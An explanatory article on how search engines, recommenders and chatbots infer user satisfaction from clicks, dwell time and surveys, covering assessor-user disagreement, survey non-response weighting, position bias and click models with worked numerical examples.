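# Inferring User Satisfaction from Clicks, Dwell Time and Other Behaviour

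## What satisfaction is and what behaviour is taken to show

Inferring satisfaction from behaviour means estimating, from what people did with a product, whether they got what they wanted, without asking them. The companies behind search engines, recommender systems (the software that picks the next video, song or post) and chatbots do this. They record which results people click, how long they stay, whether they search again and whether they return the next week. They use those records to decide which results to rank first and which version of a product to keep.

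The session below is invented, but its fields are ordinary ones. A person with a dripping kitchen tap turns to a search engine.

| Time | Event in the log |
|---|---|
| 19:04:10 | Query "kitchen tap leaking"; ten results appear |
| 19:04:18 | Click on result 1 |
| 19:04:30 | Return to the results page |
| 19:04:36 | Click on result 3 |
| 19:06:11 | Page closes |
| 19:36:11 | Thirty minutes without activity; session ends |

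The user spent 12 seconds on result 1 and 95 seconds on result 3, then did nothing more. A result's dwell time is the time between opening it and leaving it.

*Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* (2019) lists much the same fields for Microsoft's search engine Bing: the query, the application the user typed it into, the results in the order Bing displayed them, the clicks in order, and the dwell time of each click. Other logs contain less. According to *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013), the log that the internet company AOL released to academics in 2006 held an anonymous number for each user, the query, the time of the query, and the rank and address of the clicked result. It had no dwell times because it didn't record the time of the click separately.

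Even a simple figure like the 95 seconds depends on how the operator collects it. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) used Bing's logs to estimate dwell time as the gap between a click and the next click or query on the search engine. Under that method, result 1 in the tap session gets 18 seconds, which includes the time back on the results page. Result 3 gets no figure because no click or query follows it. The operator can measure the 95 seconds only if software in the browser records when the page closes.

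The larger omissions concern the user. Dumais and colleagues point out that logs do not record intent, success, attention or belief. The table does not show whether result 3 contained the right repair, whether the user read it or went to answer the door, or whether the user fixed the dripping tap.

### Satisfaction and its neighbours

Satisfaction is the user's own judgement that their need or wish was met. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) define it almost the same way in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, as the perceived fulfilment of an information need. The judgement also depends on what the user expected. Wang and Liu collected 116 search sessions from 60 people in a laboratory for *Investigating the role of in-situ user expectations in Web search*, which describes expectations as a reference point against which people evaluate a system. Someone who hoped for a two-minute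 fix may leave the tap page disappointed, while someone who feared a plumber's bill may leave it relieved. Effort also counts. *Pretrained Language Model based Web Search Ranking* (2023) cites earlier work that weighs the effort of finding information alongside its relevance.

Relevance is how well a document matches a query, usually as judged by someone other than the user. An assessor can rate result 1 as highly relevant to "kitchen tap leaking" without having a leaking tap. Usefulness is how much the result helped this user with this task. If the user had read result 1 the week before and tried its advice without success, the page would still be relevant but would not help them, which would explain the 12 seconds. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) summarises work by Mao and colleagues, who found many highly relevant documents that users did not consider useful. They also found that usefulness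 ratings tracked satisfaction more closely than outside assessors' relevance ratings did.

*Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) defines usefulness as the degree to which a document helps users achieve their task, but treats measuring it as an attempt to capture users' perceptions. Users may overlook help they received or credit a document with help it didn't give. Usefulness and satisfaction match closely, perhaps partly because the same person is asked two similar questions. Some researchers ask outsiders instead. In *Understanding Web Search Satisfaction*, three assessors read each logged session, rated every clicked document from one to four stars for its usefulness to the task, and rated satisfaction with every query on a separate scale from one to five.

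Task success is whether the user achieved what they set out to do. Unlike usefulness, it applies to the whole task rather than a single result, so a user can succeed even when every page was useless, for example because a neighbour fixed the tap. A user can also be satisfied and fail. Result 3 might recommend a new rubber washer for a tap that has a ceramic cartridge, and the user might leave the page content and discover the mistake only later. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who did not know who had written a medical answer found inaccurate AI answers about as satisfactory as doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them. The problem was the readers' ability to judge the answers, so better models would make such errors rarer without making readers better at spotting them.

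Hassan and colleagues note that the opposite mismatch also occurs, when searchers find what they need but are still quite frustrated by the process. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) named both mismatches in the title of their paper, *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*.

Engagement is the amount of interaction with a product, such as clicks, minutes spent, messages and visits. It is the easiest of these quantities to count, but the least closely related to the others. The reader might have spent the 95 seconds on result 3 scrolling past a history of plumbing to look for the diameter of a washer. A better page would have provided the answer sooner, so the reader would have been more satisfied after a shorter visit.

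Hassan and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real searches. They took 3,000 long Bing sessions, each with at least three different queries on a common subject, and had outside judges decide from the logs whether the searcher was exploring a topic or struggling to find something. The judges rated more than three quarters of the exploring sessions as successful, but fewer than half of the struggling ones. The exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and the struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting queries would therefore have been almost no help in identifying the struggling searchers, whether a high count was taken as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The searchers themselves might have disagreed with some of the judges' labels.

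### Implicit signals and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives knowingly, such as a survey answer, a star rating or a thumbs-up. An implicit signal is something the user does for their own purposes that an operator records and reads as evidence of satisfaction. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes the two by purpose and awareness, since people who give implicit feedback are pursuing their own task and may not know that a system is interpreting what they do. Everything in the tap session is implicit, including the click on result 3, which the user made to stop a leak.

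Companies want implicit signals mainly because they get so many of them. Every search leaves some trace, even if it is only the absence of a click. Explicit feedback takes effort, and Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, note that only a small percentage of users actively provide it, so it over-represents more expressive users. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) adds that explicit feedback is rare because it interrupts users, while implicit feedback costs much less to collect and places no burden on them.

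Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of satisfaction. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives examples: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift for someone else, and a user who ignored an item may never have seen it. Clear negative signals are especially scarce. The tap user did not click on results 4 to 10, but the log does not show whether they rejected those results or never scrolled that far.

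Some users also act to influence the algorithm. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that some deliberately clicked on posts to see more like them, or skipped quickly past posts to see fewer. They call this intentional implicit feedback. In one of their examples, a user hurries past videos of a kind she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. A system that treats a fast skip as dislike would be wrong about those videos, though perhaps right about the feed as a whole. The interviews show that some people do this, but not how common it is.

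### Working backwards from the act

The reasoning that leads from a log to a statement about satisfaction rests on a short causal story:

1. The page met the user's need.
2. Because the page met the need, the user felt satisfied.
3. Because the user felt satisfied, they acted in a certain way: they stayed 95 seconds and stopped searching.

A user's need leads to a feeling and then to an act, but an analyst with a log sees only the act and has to infer the feeling, and from that the need. Either inference can be wrong. A long visit can come from careful reading, from hunting for a washer size, or from a phone left on the counter. A lack of activity afterwards is equally consistent with a repaired tap and with a user who gave up, rang a plumber or asked a chatbot. And as the ceramic cartridge shows, a satisfied user may still have an unmet need.

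In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) name this kind of task and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires physics that relates the speed of sound to the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting behavioural data similarly requires a model of how mental states lead to actions, but people tend to overlook this because the meaning of a click seems obvious. Kleinberg et al. give the example of an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. It fills up with crisps because the owner cannot resist them, although the owner would rather eat fewer. More data would help the pantry predict what the owner will eat, but it could not infer what the owner wants without some theory of self-control.

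An invented example shows why the direction matters. Suppose that 60 of 100 users who open a page are satisfied, and that 70 per cent of satisfied users stay longer than a minute, compared with 30 per cent of dissatisfied users. Satisfied users then make 42 of the 54 long visits, or 78 per cent. Now suppose the page gets worse and only 40 users in 100 are satisfied, but the same share of each group stays longer than a minute. Satisfied users now make 28 of the 46 long visits, or 61 per cent, so a long visit is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it was before.

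Operators often replace the whole calculation with a cut-off. A common rule counts a click as satisfied when the visit lasts more than thirty seconds, and result 3 passes easily. Dwell time then serves as a proxy for satisfaction, which is hard to measure directly. How good a proxy it is depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above the ordinary results. Older search research treats a long visit to a result as a good sign. Below an AI overview, the same visit may mean that the summary left the question unanswered, or that it answered the question and made the user curious about something related. Because the behaviour can be ambiguous by itself, their method also uses the query, the summary and the text of the visited page.

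Collecting more data solves part of the problem. Dumais and colleagues observe that noise tends to even out over many observations, provided it has no systematic relation to what is being studied. Phones left on counters probably cause noise of this kind. But if a page layout hides the washer size from every visitor, the error is systematic, and recording more visits will not remove it.

### Correlations and A/B tests

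Researchers who want to know whether a proxy works usually begin with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. A correlation of 1 means the cases lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. In 2007, Huffman and Hochster at Google found a correlation of 0.73 between the relevance of the top three results and users' ratings of their satisfaction. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), which re-examines their data, describes this as very strong for such a simple measure.

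The correlation still leaves considerable room for exceptions. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, here about 53 per cent. For all but at most 14 cases in the 2007 data, another case had more relevant results and a less satisfied user. A correlation of this size supports statements about averages over many searches, but is much less reliable for judging one person by one tap.

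A correlation also describes the product as it was when the researchers collected the data. Even if satisfied users generally stay longer on tap pages, a change that makes people stay longer, such as splitting the instructions across four slow pages, may not satisfy them.

Companies measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Version A, the control, is usually the existing product. Suppose version B moves a repair video to the top of the results for "kitchen tap leaking", and the share of searches with a long visit is 40 per cent under A and 42 per cent under B. Because users were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including their skill at repairs. Dumais and colleagues warn against letting users opt in, since volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and against testing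 the versions in different weeks, since a holiday or news event could account for the difference.

Chance can still produce a gap of two percentage points. Analysts therefore report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With 500 users in each group and one search per user, the interval here runs from roughly −4 to +8 points, so the video may have done harm. With 50,000 in each group, it narrows to between 1.4 and 2.6, which is why such tests often need tens of thousands of observations. When analysts check many measures at once, about one in twenty will appear to have moved even if the video had no effect.

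If the larger test confirms the result, the company knows that the video caused more long visits, but not yet that it caused more satisfaction, since a video may take longer to watch than a paragraph takes to read. Dumais and colleagues describe the same difficulty with clicks: people may click more because a new design gives them more to click on, and take longer because they have more to choose between. In the researchers' view, whether that is an improvement is always a judgement call.

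## Asking users how satisfied they were

If a company cannot tell from an A/B test whether users welcomed longer visits, it can ask them. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement, so an answer measures it more directly than a click does. But answers have their own errors, because the user has to notice the question, decide to reply, remember the experience and turn it into a number.

When the person with the dripping tap returned to the results page at 19:04:30, the search engine could have asked how satisfied they were with result 1. A pop-up could have appeared over result 3, or a form at the end could have included a single rating question about the whole session. Instead of asking the user, the operator could also have paid an assessor to judge their satisfaction from the log.

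### Users and assessors rating the same searches

Liu's *Understanding Web Search Satisfaction in a Heterogeneous Environment* describes a laboratory study that collected ratings from both searchers and assessors. Mao, Liu and colleagues published the study as *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (2016). Twenty-nine undergraduates worked through twelve search tasks, such as finding the baggage rules for a flight to the United States. They rated each page they opened for usefulness and each query for satisfaction. Twenty-four assessors then rated the same material. Nine saw only a query and a page, and judged relevance. The other fifteen read the logged sessions and judged usefulness and satisfaction. The researchers dropped four participants who had rushed and three tasks with unreliable ratings, which left 25 people, 935 queries and 1,512 clicks.

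Relevance and usefulness correlated at only 0.33. Assessors called 4 per cent of the clicked pages irrelevant, while users called 32 per cent of them not useful at all. Some of those pages repeated what the user had already read, and users left others too quickly to take them in. Pages of low relevance that users found useful were rare, and most of them helped with the task as a whole but not with the current query.

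The researchers then looked for whatever best tracked the users' satisfaction with each query.

| Measure | Correlation with the user's satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Highest usefulness the user gave any clicked page | 0.75 |
| Average usefulness the user gave the clicked pages | 0.73 |
| Total usefulness the user gave the clicked pages | 0.57 |
| Highest usefulness assessors gave any clicked page | 0.58 |
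| Highest relevance assessors gave any clicked page | 0.56 |
| Satisfaction with the query, as judged by assessors | 0.51 |
| Best score based on the relevance of the top five results, ignoring clicks | 0.30 |

One good page seems to be enough, since the single best page predicts satisfaction better than the total.

The last row seems to conflict with Huffman and Hochster's *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?* (2007), which calls the link between relevance and satisfaction "surprisingly strong". Their formula reached a correlation of only 0.23 on the students' queries. However, they were predicting satisfaction with a session rather than with one query. The search engine in the later study also returned few irrelevant pages, so relevance varied too little to correlate strongly with satisfaction.

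The assessors' usefulness ratings correlated only moderately with the users' own, at 0.41. Liu also reports a test on 1,455 pairs of queries, where both queries came from the same session and the user had been more satisfied with one than the other. The assessors' satisfaction ratings put the pair in the same order as the user's 58 per cent of the time, counting ties as failures. Scores calculated from their usefulness ratings did so up to 74 per cent of the time. When satisfaction has to be judged by outsiders, it is therefore better to ask them how useful the pages were and calculate satisfaction from their answers than to ask them about satisfaction directly.

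Such labels are also a flawed test of behavioural signals, because the researchers showed the assessors how long the user had stayed on each page. An assessor who believes that long visits mean satisfaction will rate longer visits higher, and dwell time will then agree with the labels whether or not the belief is right. Software trained on some users' own ratings to predict usefulness from behaviour agreed with users at 0.46, slightly better than the assessors did.

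### Who judges, and when

The gap between users and assessors may arise because relevance and usefulness are different questions, or because users and assessors are different people. Jiang, He and Allan (2017), in *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, separated these causes by asking the searchers both questions. Twenty-eight students from two American universities spent ten minutes on each of four search tasks. Whenever a student returned from a page, the system asked five short questions about it. After the session, the students went back to every page they had opened, spent at least 30 seconds on it and rated it again.

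When the same student rated a page's relevance and usefulness after the session, the ratings correlated at 0.83. Answering both questions together may have made the answers more similar. But usefulness ratings given at the time still correlated at 0.63 with relevance ratings given later, about twice the correlation between assessors' and users' ratings. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales and different kinds of correlation. Even so, most of the gap between relevance and usefulness ratings appears to come from having different people judge them.

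The timing made less difference. Together with some background facts about the student and the session, usefulness ratings given on the spot accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in satisfaction with the session, and ratings given afterwards for 25 per cent. Once the researchers added ratings of qualities such as novelty and effort, each set accounted for 30 per cent. The later ratings better explained whether students felt they had reached their goal, and the earlier ones better explained how hard they had found the task. Jiang and colleagues suspect that ten minutes is too short for impressions to change. On-the-spot questions also interrupt the search and may change what the user does next. In this study, they took 12 seconds after an average visit of 57 seconds.

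The two usefulness ratings that a student gave the same page correlated at 0.72, which limits how closely any behavioural signal can match the ratings. If both ratings are equally noisy measures of one underlying opinion, a perfect measure of that opinion would correlate with a single rating at about 0.85, the square root of 0.72. Noise in the ratings therefore explains part of any signal's shortfall from a correlation of 1.

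Different people disagreed far more. When two students rated the usefulness of the same page out of seven, their scores matched in 26 per cent of cases if they rated it on the spot and 30 per cent if they rated it afterwards. Their scores differed by about one and a half points on average. So an assessor who disagrees with a user may be no worse a judge than another user would be.

Outsiders can struggle to agree on how satisfied a user was, even in conversations, where people state their needs in full sentences. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) had 51 people bring their own questions to a search assistant played by human helpers. The users rated each reply and then the whole conversation on a five-grade scale. Nine assessors, in groups of three, rated the same conversations. At first, their agreement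 on a chance-corrected measure was slightly lower than chance would predict. Yet in more than 85 per cent of cases, at least two of the three gave the same grade and the third was at most one grade away. Much of the disagreement was over whether a user was "satisfied" or "highly satisfied".

When all three assessors chose the same grade, the user had chosen it too in 62 per cent of conversations and 71 per cent of single replies. Merging the top two grades raised both figures to about 91 per cent. When the assessors split two to one, the user agreed with the dissenter about a third of the time, even after merging, so a majority vote loses information about the user's view. Discussion brought the assessors to almost complete agreement on whole conversations, but outsiders can agree and still be wrong about what the user felt.

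Outsiders seldom know what the user wanted. Awadallah, Song and He (2011) cite this as a weakness of judges' labels in *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric and its Application on Improving Relevance*. They ran a large study that asked searchers themselves to rate the entire task.

### The best moment and the last one

A rating of a whole session combines several experiences that people do not weigh equally. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study of complex search tasks in which satisfaction with the session correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the last query. Ratings of single queries also varied with the other queries in the session, so a mediocre page may look better after two bad ones. *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* (2020) finds, across 1,840 sessions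 from three datasets, that the peak and the end of a session both significantly affected how users rated it.

Suppose one person would rate three successive searches 5, 2 and 2, and another would rate them 2, 2 and 5. Both average 3. If people judged a session by the mean of its best and last moments, the first person would rate the session 3.5 and the second would rate it 5. A company that compared these session ratings would conclude that it had served the second person much better, although the average search was equally good for both.

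Whether this counts as an error depends on what the rating is for. Searches usually stop because the user has found the answer or given up, so the last query is better evidence than the earlier ones of how the task turned out. Someone who fixes the tap on the third attempt has good reason to be pleased. But if the company wants to know how much the first two attempts irritated the user, the session rating will understate it.

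Adding up a user's ratings of the parts of a task does not give their satisfaction with the whole. In Liu's data, the total usefulness of the pages a person opened barely correlated with their satisfaction with the task (0.11), while the average usefulness per click had a correlation of 0.53. People open more useful pages in long sessions, but sessions are often long because the task is going badly. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about voice-controlled assistants. Satisfaction with making a phone call depended on whether the call went through, while satisfaction with planning a night out depended on how much effort the planning took.

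### Who answers

In a laboratory everyone answers. In a live product most people ignore the question, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

If 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 6 per cent of them answer a survey, there will be 36 positive answers. If 2 per cent of the other 400 answer, there will be 8 negative ones. Of the 44 answers, 82 per cent are positive, although only 60 per cent of users are satisfied. Surveying a million users would produce the same 82 per cent with a narrower confidence interval.

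The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each answer by one divided by the probability of receiving it. A satisfied user had a 6 per cent chance of answering, so each positive answer represents 1/0.06, or about 16.7 people, and the 36 positive answers represent 600. Dissatisfied users had a 2 per cent chance, so the 8 negative answers represent 50 people each, or 400 in total. This brings the estimate back to 600 satisfied users out of 1,000, or 60 per cent.

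To do this sum directly, however, the operator would need to know the reply rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, and therefore how many there were of each, which is what the survey was supposed to find out. Analysts instead estimate reply rates from things they can observe about everyone, such as how often a person visits. The table splits the same 1,000 users in this way.

| | Frequent visitors | Occasional visitors |
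|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 600 |
| Satisfied users (unknown to the operator) | 400 | 200 |
| Reply rate | 8% | 2% |
| Positive answers | 32 | 4 |
| Negative answers | 0 | 8 |
| People each answer stands for | 12.5 | 50 |
| Estimated satisfied users | 400 | 200 |

Weighting by visiting habits gives the correct figure of 600 satisfied users out of 1,000 because, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to reply. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of each group are satisfied, and that in both groups satisfied people reply at 6 per cent and dissatisfied people at 2 per cent. Both groups then have a reply rate of 4.4 per cent, every answer gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 82 per cent. The operator cannot tell from the answers whether satisfied people within a group are more likely to reply, so weighting relies on the assumption that they are not.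 Every kind of user must also have some chance of replying, because a group that never replies provides no answers to weight.

Large weights also make the estimate more variable. If one occasional visitor in the table had ticked the other box, it would have moved by five percentage points.

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues applied the method to a large commercial recommender system at Google. The system asked users to rate an item they had recently consumed, and users answered about 2 per cent of the requests. Response rates rose with satisfaction scores, as in the example above. The researchers trained a neural network to predict both how satisfied a user would be with an item and whether the user would answer a survey about it. When training it to predict satisfaction, they gave more weight to answers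 from users it predicted were unlikely to answer. They capped the weights to keep a few rare answers from dominating, which made the estimates steadier but left some bias.

The new model predicted satisfaction more accurately for users unlikely to respond, without getting worse for the rest. That check could use only people who had responded, so it provides little direct evidence about those who never do. Christakopoulou and colleagues also ran an A/B test in which the model's predictions helped rank recommendations. Their live measure of unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among users who seldom answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

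*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomly assigning users to two versions of a product does not solve the problem either, because people in both groups still choose whether to reply. Suppose each version satisfies 600 of 1,000 users, but version B makes the dissatisfied ones more inclined to complain, so that 3 per cent of them answer instead of 2. If 36 satisfied users answer in both groups, negative answers rise from 8 to 12 and reported satisfaction drops from 82 to 75 per cent, although nobody's satisfaction has changed. Star ratings and the thumbs-up clicks that some chatbot developers use in training have the same weakness.

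Asking users for feedback may also affect their experience. *When a voice assistant asks for feedback*, an Amazon paper, treats the request itself as a product change and compares customers who received it with customers who did not in an A/B test.

### One question under a video

The most direct use of survey answers is to train the recommender on them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A small box at the bottom of the screen shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without stopping playback. The "uncertain" option means that people with no clear opinion don't have to invent one.

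The box appears on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and viewers click on it less than 2 per cent of the time, which gives fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. There is so much more data on likes, skips and seconds watched that the answers would have little effect in ordinary training. The researchers therefore gave the answers a small, separate set of parameters that behavioural data could not overwrite. This part of the model learned to score videos that people had called satisfying above those they had called dissatisfying. A further training step then moved the main model's ranking closer to this order.

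In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both. The gains are small, and they were measured partly with the same questionnaire that the model was trained on.

The question box appears only after seven seconds of viewing or at the halfway point, so that people judge something they have watched. But a viewer who swipes away a bad video after two seconds usually won't see it. The strongest rejections would therefore be missing even if everyone who saw the question answered it, and weighting the collected answers cannot restore them.

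A smaller operator may get too few answers to weight. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that emails subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press articles. Many readers of such newsletters skim the headlines and never click, so their behaviour may reveal little about whether they liked the selection. The team sends a short weekly survey that rotates through topics, with a single question on each. Unpaid subscribers showed "very low engagement" with it, and the team is considering whether to offer incentives. Readers who never click are the ones the survey was most needed for, but they are also the hardest to correct for, because they leave little data from which to estimate their chance of replying.

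### Yardstick or one more proxy

The argument for judging other measures against surveys is that satisfaction is the user's own judgement, so nobody else can overrule it. The assessors' record suggests that outsiders often guess it wrong. Li, He and colleagues similarly argue that asking people directly is an effective way to capture their experience. Survey answers can also show that a company has misread its logs. Without them, a company that equates long visits with satisfaction cannot discover that its users stayed because they were searching for a detail such as a washer size.

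The counterargument is that ticking a box is also behaviour, so analysts have to infer the feeling from it as they do from a click. The Kuaishou researchers checked their questionnaire against other behaviour. People who answered "dissatisfied" had shown less positive behaviour towards that video than usual for them, and people who answered "satisfied" had shown more. This is reassuring, but it becomes circular if other researchers then use such answers to prove that the behaviour measures satisfaction. When a person's answer and behaviour disagree, the check also can't show which one is wrong.

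Surveys measure satisfaction better than behaviour does, but only when the analyst knows who was asked, when they were asked, and who did not reply. They cannot establish usefulness, because people also give good ratings to chatbot answers that are wrong. A company can test for response bias without guessing what non-respondents think. It can pick a few hundred users at random, pay them enough that nearly all of them reply, and compare their answers with those of the volunteers. Payment may make some people kinder or more careless in their ratings, but a difference between 60 and 82 per cent would still be easy to see.

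## What a click shows

The log records every click, so clicks avoid the non-response that distorts surveys. But a click comes too early to be a judgement of satisfaction, because the user is choosing between descriptions before finding out whether the content is any good. When the person with the dripping tap clicked on result 1, they had seen only a title, a line or two of text and a web address.

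Several things influence that choice, and the log doesn't record which of them led to a click. Users have to notice a result before they can click on it, and they look mostly at the top of the list. They may also trust the search engine to put the best result first. The description has to appeal to them, which in a search usually means that they expect the page to help with their task. In other settings, the appeal may have little to do with usefulness. *What prompts users to click on news headlines?* found that readers were drawn to headlines with images, distinctive punctuation, labels showing that a story was recent or popular, and a central place on the homepage. An editor could change most of these without rewriting the article.

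### Watching where searchers look

Eye tracking lets researchers distinguish the results people look at from the ones they click. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recruited 34 undergraduates at Cornell University and got usable eye recordings from 29. The students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is.

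The students generally read Google's results from top to bottom. They looked at the first two about equally often and at the lower ones much less, especially those they had to scroll to see. Yet they clicked on the first result far more often than on the second. Either the first result was usually better, or the students favoured it because it came first.

To find out which, the researchers ran a second round with 22 students. Some saw Google's normal ranking, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected that the results might have been altered. Judges who had not taken part then ranked the descriptions by how promising they looked. The table covers searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results and the judges thought one was better than the other. Its numbering follows the order the students saw.

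| Ranking | Better description, according to the judges | Clicked only result 1 | Clicked only result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Result 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Result 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | Result 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Result 2 | 10 | 7 |

In the two rankings combined, students chose the better description in 34 of 36 cases when it came first, but in only 9 of 24 when it came second. A fuller article, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), reports that a difference as large as the one within each ranking would arise about three times in 1,000 if position had no effect.

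They call this effect trust bias, although the 2007 article presents trust as a conjecture about the cause. Another possible cause is that some students who passed over a better second result never read it. In the first-round recordings, students had looked at result 2 before only 57 per cent of their clicks on result 1.

Trusting the ranking can also be sensible. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) argues that rank carries information about relevance and that users understand this. If two descriptions look equally promising and the search engine is usually right, the higher one is more likely to be relevant. This trust is still a problem for the operator, because the clicks it produces are not independent evidence that the ranking is good.

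The students' clicks also depended on the alternatives. With the list reversed, they clicked less often (0.64 times per query, compared with 0.80) and on worse results. Judges had ranked the descriptions on each page, with 1 as the most promising, and the students' clicks had an average rank of 2.45 with the reversed list and 2.10 with the normal one. A mediocre page can therefore get a click because the results around it are worse, and an operator who counts each click as an endorsement will overrate it.

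### Clicks as comparisons

Joachims and colleagues proposed treating clicks as comparisons instead. Under their rule "Click > Skip Above", a click on a result counts as a preference for it over any higher result the user skipped. The tap user clicked on results 1 and 3, so the rule gives only one preference, for result 3 over result 2. It gives no preference between results 1 and 3, since the user clicked on both, and none involving results 4 to 10, which the user may not have seen.

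In the first round, 80.8 per cent of the preferences inferred in this way matched the judges' preferences. Guessing would have matched 50 per cent, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. The rule matched the judges about as often when the researchers changed the order of the results, in 79.6 per cent of cases with the top two swapped and 83.0 per cent with the list reversed.

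Those figures concern descriptions, but in the second round judges also read the pages themselves. Their ratings agreed with the clicks 78.2 per cent of the time for pages and 83.1 per cent for descriptions, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Two judges who read the same pages agreed with each other 86.4 per cent of the time. For these ten questions, then, a promising description usually led to a relevant page.

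Comparing a clicked result with a skipped result above it works better than giving each an absolute score, because the comparison removes much of what distorts a click. The user has probably seen both results. Students had looked at result 2 in 83 per cent of cases before they clicked on result 3. Any trust in the ranking favours the skipped result, so it cannot explain the click. Both results also come from the same page, so the quality of the surrounding results affects them equally.

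A click is weaker evidence for a preference that agrees with the ranking than for one that goes against it. Joachims and colleagues also tested a rule that prefers a clicked result to an unclicked one directly below it. In the first round it matched the judges 84.1 per cent of the time, a higher rate than "Click > Skip Above". But someone who always clicked the first result would have scored 62.4 per cent, because Google's ranking was already fairly good. With the list reversed, the rule's accuracy was only 70.0 per cent.

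Under the better rule, a click on result 1 produces no preference, since there is nothing above it to skip, and the rule can only suggest moving a lower result up. It also cannot show whether either result was good enough. If the tap user had picked the better of two useless pages, the comparison would have been right even though neither page helped. Tests that mix the results of two rankings in one list and count the clicks on each have the same limit. The 80.8 per cent measures agreement with outsiders about relevance, and nobody asked the students whether they were satisfied.

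### Correcting for position

An operator with millions of searches can also try to remove the effect of position from the click counts. A simple method is to compare a result's clicks with the average for its rank. If results at rank 3 usually receive clicks in 12 per cent of searches, one that receives them in 20 per cent is doing better than its position would predict. Agichtein, Brill and Dumais (2006), in *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, used such deviations, along with dwell time and other signals, to improve the ranking of a major search engine. On a sample of 3,000 queries, behavioural data improved the accuracy of the rankings they tested by up to 31 per cent. Their method pools many users' actions because a single user's are so noisy, but more than half of the queries that search engines receive are unique and have no earlier clicks to pool.

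The position-based model makes the correction explicit. De Leon-Martinez, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, give it in this form:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(attractive)

P(examined) is the probability that a user looks at a given position. P(attractive) is the probability that a user who looks at a given result clicks on it. Under the model's assumptions, P(examined) depends only on the position and P(attractive) depends only on the result.

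Suppose a results page receives 1,000 views, and users examine the first result in 90 per cent of them and the third in 40 per cent.

| | Result at rank 1 | Result at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Times users examine it | 900 | 400 |
| Clicks | 270 | 200 |
| Attractiveness | 270 ÷ 900 = 0.3 | 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5 |

The result with fewer clicks was more attractive. The model predicts that swapping the two would give the new first result 450 clicks and the new third result 120, a total of 570 instead of 470.

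The answer depends on the 90 and 40 per cent, which are not in the log. The click counts are equally consistent with users examining rank 3 on 80 per cent of views. In that case, the attractiveness of the result there would be 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25, and the result at rank 1 would be the more attractive after all.

Showing the same result at different ranks can decide between them. Suppose the result from rank 3 receives 450 clicks per 1,000 views when the operator moves it to rank 1. Under the model, the difference must come from examination, so users look at rank 3 about 44 per cent as often as at rank 1 (200 ÷ 450). That fits examination rates of 40 and 90 per cent and rules out 80 and 90. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove a similar condition for the neural networks that many companies use to make this correction. Either enough results must appear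 at more than one rank to link all the ranks through a chain of swaps, or results at different ranks must have similar enough features to stand in for one another.

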